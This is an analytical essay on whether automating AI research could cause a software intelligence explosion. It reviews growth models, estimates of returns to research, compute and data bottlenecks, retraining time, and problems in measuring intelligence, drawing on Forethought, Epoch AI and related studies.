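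Some later results were larger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. The software company Schrödinger used it to make its models of forces between atoms train and run about four times faster. These companies' code may have had more room for improvement than Google's. AlphaEvolve also proposed a circuit that Google built into its next generation of AI chips. In two days, it found better rules for managing fast-access memory, a task that had taken people months.

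Similar searches don't require Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It also reports good results for the cost with models that anyone can download. But better models seem to help. When Novikov and colleagues replaced AlphaEvolve's mix of models with a single small one, its results on matrix multiplication got worse.

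The scheduling rule is only a few lines long, so finding it took far more compute than using it once. It is also common for a program to take more compute to run than to write. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, a programmer who spends an hour writing a program performs about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, and the New Carlisle data centre could use more than that running the program for a hundredth of a second. By contrast, a human brain would have to run for about 3 × 10^18 years to match the 10^41 FLOP in Cotra's estimate for evolution. Designing a system can therefore take much more or much less compute than running it, and a designer does not necessarily take more compute to run than its successor.

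## Improving software on a fixed stock of chips

AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% without new chips. If AI systems found such savings fast enough, and each saving let more or better AI systems work on the next one, progress could accelerate on hardware a company already owns. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). "Software" here means everything except the chips, including training methods, network designs, data, and the tools and prompts around a model.

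Eth and Davidson make the strongest modern case that successors need no extra hardware. Their argument depends on a number that researchers can try to measure, whereas Good assumed that each machine could design a better one.

Existing chips could support a lot of research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. Models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours, so the chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction. They assume that an AI as good as an expert would need no more compute to run than current models, which may be optimistic.

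### The growth model

The usual model comes from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of software, measured by how much research a given amount of compute can do. When A doubles, the same chips do twice as much.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because they duplicate work and have to coordinate.
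- β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. With a fixed amount of labour, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in A would slow down. But once AI does all the research, labour depends on the software. If C is the compute available to run AI researchers, then L = C·A. Putting this into the equation gives:

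dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). Since C is fixed, only A^(λ−β) changes. The growth rate therefore rises with A if λ > β, that is, if r = λ/β > 1. More chips would make every stage faster, but in this model they would not change whether progress accelerates.

Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both quantities equal 1 when λ equals β, but they generally differ otherwise. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, Ord's r is 1.1, while λ/β is 1.2. From here on, r means λ/β.

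With those values, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If β is 0.75 instead, each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last. The first doubling in the table is set at six months, Eth and Davidson's rough estimate of the recent pace.

| λ = 0.6 and | r | Each doubling takes | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
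|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% less time | 3.7 years | 5.6 years |
| β = 0.6 | 1 | the same time | 5 years | 10 years |
| β = 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% more time | 8.3 years | 32 years |

In the first row, even infinitely many doublings take only 7.5 years, so the model must stop holding before then. The rows differ little at first but enormously later, although β varies only from 0.5 to 0.75.

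Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and AI researchers start out doubling the level of software in a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in under a year.

### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. If software and the research workforce both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of the workforce. This is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

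Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition. Epoch AI found that the training efficiency of these systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Comparing this with the number of researchers in the field gave an r of 1.4. Eth and Davidson also looked at less relevant fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
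| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is especially rough. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4, but most of those programmers were not trying to invent better algorithms.

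Eth and Davidson then adjust upward by up to a factor of two for improvements after pre-training, and by up to another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. They lower it to about 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while researchers were getting more chips for experiments every year. The final range includes values well below 1, and the adjustments are large compared with the distance between 1.4 and 1, so the historical data make an explosion plausible but not the expected result.

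Newer estimates leave the same uncertainty. Chan and colleagues use work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. In two of the three, the 90% interval includes values below 1. Averaging the central estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 24% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half.

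That speed depends on an unusually high λ of 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. The standard model assumes that λ is at most 1. If r stays the same and λ is 0.6, each doubling takes only 11% less time than the one before, and the tenfold speed-up takes about three years. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does so also depends on λ.

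Another problem is that most estimates of r use the compute needed to train an AI system, whereas A in the model is the research that a chip can do when it runs a finished one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) relies mainly on how quickly the compute needed to run a model at a fixed test score has fallen, and combines this with three estimates from training. Efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold), and research staff grew at 0.86 (about 2.4-fold). Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

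The second condition in Tadepalli's model is that AI takes over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. AI companies could probably settle much of this question by publishing better efficiency data.

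### How large an explosion might be

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulates what happens after AI takes over all AI research. Davidson and Houlden suppose that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each is equally capable but thinks 30 times faster. This multiplies research labour by 900. The simulations draw three main quantities at random:

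| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible improvement before software reaches its limits | 10^6 times | 10^11 times | 10^16 times |

The initial speed-up is far below 900 because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and share a fixed amount of compute for experiments. Surveys of AI researchers implied speed-ups of 10 to 28 times, and a simple economic formula gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious.

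They estimate r by starting from the 1.4 for image recognition. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 for improvements after pre-training. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for algorithms that work only on ever larger hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because people will already have made the easier discoveries by 2030. Only the initial 1.4 was measured directly, so it is partly luck that the final figure is so close to it.

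Davidson and Houlden also give labour half the weight in research and experiments the other half. This lowers the exponent on labour from 0.6 to 0.3. With β at 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last.

The limit on software is the most speculative of the three quantities. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train. Matching the efficiency of human learning, which takes about 10^24 FLOP, would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 10,000. They guess that AI could go further and learn 10^4 to 10^10 times more efficiently than people, partly because people have short lives and spend much of their time on irrelevant material. In the simulations, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. With the median values, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach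 the limit, and progress then begins to slow.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of progress means the combined gains from chips and software over a year at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software gains. They compare three years of progress with the step from GPT-2 to ChatGPT.

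Much of the result comes from the initial speed-up rather than from acceleration. If software progress stayed at its initial faster pace, the same range of speed-ups would give a 60% chance of three years' progress in one year and a 17% chance of ten. The full simulations give almost the same chances, because later acceleration and the slowdown near the limits roughly cancel out. Acceleration matters more over four months, where a constant pace would give only a 21% chance of three years' progress and no chance of ten. So people who doubt that r is above 1 still have reason to take the one-year forecast seriously if they accept the initial speed-up.

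Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It assumes that capability will keep rising with effective compute as it has in the past, but AI above human level would need better training data than people can write. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that the need for better data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

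The model also keeps the stock of chips fixed, although companies would probably go on buying them. Even researchers who expect an intelligence explosion consider the version without new hardware the least certain. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone can sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, compared with about 65% for AI that improves chip technology and about 80% for AI that expands chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines several such feedback loops. In one of its simulations, AI does all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

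### Training each new model

A leading AI model takes about three months to train. If every software improvement required a new training run, AI researchers who found improvements every few days would spend most of their time waiting for the next model.

Eth and Davidson reply that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, the company could finish a run in a third of the time and still give the new model ten times as much effective compute. Some improvements, such as better tools or further training on particular skills, don't require a new model.

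In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates how much retraining slows acceleration. On his rough median assumptions, software has to double about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the company also has to halve the training time. This takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

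A simple spreadsheet model gives much longer delays. It calculates how long software would take to reach infinity after AI takes over the research:

| Doublings needed for progress to become twice as fast | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

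The two methods give different results because the 20% figure is based on the assumption that companies gradually shorten their training runs as AI takes over more of the research. In the spreadsheet, AI takes over while runs still last a month or more. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs still take about three months when it starts. This is another reason to doubt a jump within weeks of AGI, but it is a weak objection to forecasts of a year or two.

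### Generation time

Eth and Davidson write that training runs "could eventually approach zero duration". Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time, his term for the time a whole round of improvement takes, could get arbitrarily close to zero. The generation time matters because the growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next, but a company has to find an improvement, build it into an AI system and put that system to work.

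Ord therefore models improvement in separate rounds. A_n is the level of AI after n rounds, and T_n is the time that round n takes. He proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total.
2. A_n eventually passes every finite level.

If each round takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and A becomes infinite even if each round adds only one unit. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they also get shorter, but their total length grows without limit, so A stays finite at every date, however much each round adds.

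If generation times don't shrink towards zero, the curve has no vertical asymptote (a date at which it shoots up to infinity), even if r is above 1. Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each round takes a month, and AI improves by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. It improves about 300-fold in the first year and about 260,000-fold in the second, but the total improvement is finite at every date.

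Ord thinks a likely course is that rounds get shorter as AI replaces human researchers, until they reach some minimum length. Growth would speed up while the rounds were getting shorter, then continue at a steady but much higher percentage rate, and finally slow down as AI approached a ceiling.

The minimum might matter less than it seems. In Eth and Davidson's example, training gets three times shorter for each 30-fold gain in efficiency. Four such steps would cut a 90-day run to about one day, but they would require efficiency to improve about 800,000-fold. That is close to the lowest of Davidson and Houlden's estimates of how far software can improve, so a company might run out of software improvements while it could still shorten training. Even if each round took a month and only doubled A, A would rise about 4,000-fold in a year, compared with fourfold at the recent pace of one doubling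 every six months.

Ord's result therefore rules out a literal singularity, which he doubts anyone in the field expects, but still allows very fast progress. It also weakens the evidence from r, because the test for a vertical asymptote depends on the whole future course of improvement. Measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or exclude an asymptote without strong assumptions about how the curve continues.

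### Dividing the work

The growth model also assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. If λ is 0.6, a billion times as many researchers always make progress about 250,000 times as fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, build and test changes in sequence. AI experiments also include long chains of calculations, each of which has to wait for the one before.

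Trammell argues that progress depends on how quickly the methods for dividing and coordinating research improve. If they keep pace with the growing number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than AI itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation might raise the growth rate once without further acceleration. On this view, r must still be at least 1 for an explosion on fixed inputs, but exceeding 1 is no longer enough to guarantee it.

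AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their code and results. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, but there is little research on how far such gains could continue. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

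## Whether research is limited by compute for experiments

Even perfectly coordinated AI researchers would have to share a fixed number of chips to test their ideas. Developers usually can't tell from a design alone whether it will work, so they train models with it and measure the results. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers, most of them might soon be waiting for an experiment to finish. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

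Some people reply that progress would still be very fast once AI was making the best possible use of every chip. Sceptics answer that ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last. With a fixed number of chips, progress would then slow down again.

Small experiments don't always predict what will work at large scale. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The opposite also happens. Training a model to reason before answering would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it became very important for later, larger models.

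### A formula with two inputs

Economists often describe production from two inputs with this formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is the pace of software progress, compared with today's.
- K is compute for experiments and L is research labour. Both equal 1 today.
- α is the weight on compute.
- ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), expresses the same thing as ρ on another scale: σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other if σ is above 1, but the scarcer input limits total output if σ is below 1.

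If ρ is negative and labour grows without limit while compute stays fixed, L^ρ approaches zero and Y can't exceed α^(1/ρ) × K. Davidson's main illustration uses equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, so even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress at most 32-fold (0.5^(−5)).

| ρ | σ | Speed-up from 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
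|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Davidson says economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. An earlier Epoch AI post used a σ of 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, progress could become at most about six times faster than it is today.

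The ceiling also depends on the weights, which Davidson keeps equal throughout. With ρ at −0.2, a weight of two-thirds on compute lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6, and a weight of one-third raises it to 243.

### Davidson's counterarguments

Davidson doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. Economists have usually observed the ratio of labour to capital change by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply labour by thousands or millions. The rows of the table hardly differ for small changes, so it is very hard to tell from such data which row is right.

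Most of the estimates also cover short periods. Over the long run, economies behave more as if ρ were zero, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers typically guessed that progress would be six times faster if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

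A more important counterargument is that researchers need experiments, and they can run more of them without more chips. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Sceptics may reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative. But the largest runs have grown much faster than the total supply of chips, so the world has been able to run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, and software progress has not slowed down. This is good evidence against the most extreme kind of bottleneck, although it is weakened by the fact that the growing training runs contributed to the measured progress.

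Davidson also points out that a company needs only one route around the bottleneck. It might learn to predict large runs from small ones, stop failing experiments earlier, or improve the tools around a model instead of the model. For these reasons, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. This estimate is based on intuition about the maximum speed, since nobody has observed research with unlimited labour.

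Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure σ in AI research itself. They use data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, but have only 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

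Their model adds experiment compute to the growth equation for a fixed stock of chips, in which progress accelerates if r is above 1. With two inputs, the condition depends on σ:

| σ | Condition for an explosion on fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r times labour's weight is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

In the last case, extra AI labour eventually adds almost nothing. Progress could then accelerate only if it could also have accelerated with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

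The middle case also requires a high r. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight is one-third, r has to be above 3, so the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues use would all be too low.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assume that companies do their research as cheaply as they can. A company will then use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages:

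ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. If σ is 0, the company will not change the amount of compute it uses per employee. If σ is 1, it will use twice as much per employee, and if σ is 2.58, it will use six times as much.

The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58. As compute became much cheaper, companies used so much more of it that its share of their spending grew. That is what we would expect if compute and labour could easily replace each other.

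But companies may have bought more compute because larger models needed larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore replaces research compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which they calculate by dividing research compute by training compute. If the price of a FLOP falls by 30% in a year while the largest training run grows fourfold, an experiment using a fixed fraction of that run's compute becomes 2.8 times as expensive. Companies were spending a growing share of their money on these experiments even as they became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't replace them with staff.

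This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments. Better algorithms alone would not remove this bottleneck, because they make experiments and final training runs more efficient in the same proportion. Learning to extrapolate from smaller experiments would help, but Whitfill and Wu assume that ability stays constant.

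The data are poor. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report on how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training in 2024, and they applied its ratio of one to three to every company and year. In the second version, the number of frontier-size experiments is therefore constant by assumption. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Their staff numbers include people who did no research, and they pieced together many of the wages from job adverts and salary websites.

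We can't tell from the study whether σ is above or below 1, because it has so few observations and gives two opposite answers. It does show that the answer depends largely on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Scaling laws already allow some predictions from very small runs, and AI researchers might find better ways to make them. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so its finding that both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of simulations doesn't account for this bottleneck.

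### Improvements that depend on scale

A shortage of training compute could also limit software progress, even if experiments needed no compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In its main model, an improvement is assumed to save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Allowing the slope of the scaling law to change barely changed the model's fit to past data.

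Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. They also reversed later improvements one at a time in a small modern Transformer. Most of these improvements had each saved less than half the compute. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, reduced the compute needed to reach a modest level of performance by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

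The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases, so this ratio keeps growing. If the LSTM's scaling exponent were 20% smaller than the Transformer's, the ratio would grow as C^0.2, where C is the LSTM's training compute. Every 100,000-fold increase in C would then multiply the ratio by ten.

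Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Other changes they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The gains from the first two changes depend on scale. The second change came when developers adopted Hoffmann's scaling law, which calls for more training data than Kaplan's as compute grows. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the total progress in algorithms on a logarithmic scale. For training runs of only 10^16 FLOP, all the progress in algorithms might amount to a gain of about 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

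These figures come from a very long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, over 100,000 times less than the scale in the table. Better settings for the LSTM could also narrow the gap, and the total leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Still, the experiments are good evidence that a single number can't describe software progress at every scale.

Measured gains in efficiency can continue without any new ideas. A series of ever larger Transformers of one modern type seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with the LSTM, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers of the same size stays at a factor of two. The apparent 63% gain comes from larger training runs and would stop if the runs stopped growing.

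This could make a large difference to r. In a 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought considers the possibility that algorithms would have improved half as fast if training compute had stayed constant. That would halve r and "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion.

Ho's review for Epoch AI also includes a correction in the other direction. Earlier estimates of r often assumed that efficiency triples each year, but Ho's best guess is that it grows tenfold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. This change would roughly double r (log 10/log 3 = 2.1) and cancel the halving. Both corrections are very imprecise. Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he had thought, but still gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year, which is within Davidson's range for a similar event.

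Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how limited training compute could completely block gains from better algorithms. In it, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also rises.

They also give a good reason why past research may be a poor guide to research with a fixed stock of chips. Developers had more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that worked well at large scale. If their compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as many university groups already do. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

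### Better data

Some of the progress that researchers credit to algorithms probably came from better training data. Millidge (2025) argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, though he sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. Developers used to train models on largely unfiltered web pages, but they now select text carefully, add examples written by other models, and pay specialists to produce material for particular skills.

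Ho finds the argument plausible partly because network designs have changed little. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, but the differences between their algorithms don't seem large enough to explain that.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea by combining public training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, while better methods improved it 3.7-fold.

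The result may not hold for frontier models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit most from careful selection of training text, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. A test on small models also can't measure the benefit of the many improvements in methods that made it possible to train large ones. Most of the datasets were selected from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can filter it.

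If data is the main source of progress, an AI company might improve its models without larger training runs. Automated researchers could try many selections of data and keep the best, though each trial would use some experiment compute. New data can also take a lot of compute to make. DistilBERT, a small language model, was trained to imitate a larger one called BERT and kept 97% of its abilities. This training, called distillation, took only 3% of the compute used to train BERT, but BERT had to be trained first. Efficiency estimates usually leave out the larger model's compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the roughly threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models.

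Forethought's essay on data predicts a slowdown, partly because there would be no more human expertise to collect. AI systems would have to produce better examples than any in their training data, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one. New techniques would also lack the millions of human-written explanations and programs from which AI systems learned the old ones. The essay predicts that each step might take 50% longer but that steps would still get shorter over time. That prediction holds if the percentage delay is about the same at every step. If each new technique were harder to teach than the last, the delays would grow and might outweigh the acceleration.

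### Which inputs can run short

Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that could hold back the improvement loop: human labour, data, compute for experiments, compute for training, and compute for running AI researchers. A company that can't run enough experiments finds fewer improvements, while one without enough training compute may find improvements that it can't use fully. Human labour could become scarce if AI can do most parts of research but lacks judgement about which problems to work on.

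A loop can also start quickly and then stall, like Yampolskiy's program that speeds up other programs. Code that already runs at half of a chip's top speed can become at most twice as fast. Progress then depends on other kinds of improvement, which the AI may be worse at finding.

Cunningham and colleagues report a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found speed-ups cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. Human contributors estimated that each further 1% speed-up cost about $2,500 of their labour. The agents' spending covered both their own running costs and the chips for experiments, so the result suggests that they ran out of good ideas as well as cheap speed-ups. The result comes from one task and a single run of the agent, and newer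 models may do better.

### Measuring the bottleneck

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. A company could save money by varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. It could save even more by asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

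The survey would be easy to run but hard to interpret. Under the two-input formula with equal weights, doubling the staff would make progress 1.41 times as fast if σ is 1, and 1.38 times as fast if σ is 0.71. Managers could not reliably tell these apart, even though the speedup from adding staff has no limit in the first case and stays below sixfold in the second.

Testing large changes in compute would be more informative. A team with its usual staff and a thousandth of its usual compute should keep about 3% of its pace if σ is 1, but only 0.5% if σ is 0.71. The test would have to last long enough for the team to change how it works. Otherwise it would measure the short-run effect, which Davidson expects to be worse.

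Other experiments could test whether improvements found in small runs also work in large ones. Ho suggests repeating tests like those of Gundlach and colleagues with much more compute, and measuring progress in post-training. Only a few companies have enough chips to do this at the frontier. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring those companies to report in a standard form on matters including how far compute limits their progress. Better estimates of r would also need figures on how the companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

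### Finding a successor and running it

A successor could take more compute to find than the present system did, but less to run, if developers can identify the right design only by testing it at close to full size. Suppose there are 50 promising designs. One would produce a better system, and each copy would run on a tenth of the hardware that a copy of the present system needs, but this design's advantage appears only in training runs of at least 10^24 FLOP. Testing all 50 designs at that size would take 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a tenth of Grok 4's training compute.

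The compute needed for the search in this example depends on how well the designer can predict the results. If it could rule out 45 designs by reasoning, it would need a tenth of the experiment compute. If it could recognise the right design from runs a thousand times smaller, it could test all 50 with less compute than one full-size test needs. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale, so a company that tested only small models would reject them.

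## More copies or greater intelligence

A researcher who can rule out most designs by reasoning needs fewer experiments than one who has to test them all. Most growth models leave out this difference. In the standard model, doubling the level of software lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers, without any of them having to be more intelligent.

Ord therefore says that the standard model describes an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". In his view, researchers still have to model an actual intelligence explosion. Efficiency is much easier to work with, because people can measure how much compute a task takes but don't agree on how to measure intelligence.

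Ord still thinks the model is useful as something of a lower bound. At every stage, AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent instead of cheaper to run, and the fastest route presumably includes both. The model allows only cheaper copies, so it should underestimate what they could achieve.

That reasoning depends on the rest of the model being right. The model starts with AI that does research as well as people, and is built on the assumption that extra copies are a good substitute for better researchers. If they are a poor substitute, the model could overestimate progress.

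### A unit for intelligence

Putting intelligence itself into a growth equation requires deciding what to measure. Ord gives the example of the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently. On that view, a system that learned the same skills from a thousandth of the data would be more intelligent, even if it scored no better on any test. Measuring capability directly still requires deciding how much mathematics should count compared with, say, writing.

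These arguments also need a scale for measuring progress. Progress in chess looks linear when measured in rating points but exponential when measured in the odds of winning, and Ord thinks it is unclear which description is right.

Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose an AI system scores 2 on some measure, and its successors score 4, 16 and 256 over the next three years. The growth rate rises every year, as it would in an intelligence explosion. If the scale instead uses the base-2 logarithm of those scores, the systems score 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth. Taking the logarithm again gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is linear growth.

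Ord shows that one result doesn't depend on this choice, because if a measure reaches infinity at some date, its logarithm does too. But this doesn't help much in predicting how fast AI will improve.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. METR's time horizon, for example, is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and the next version, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to time horizon, that update would have added more ability than all previous work on AI.

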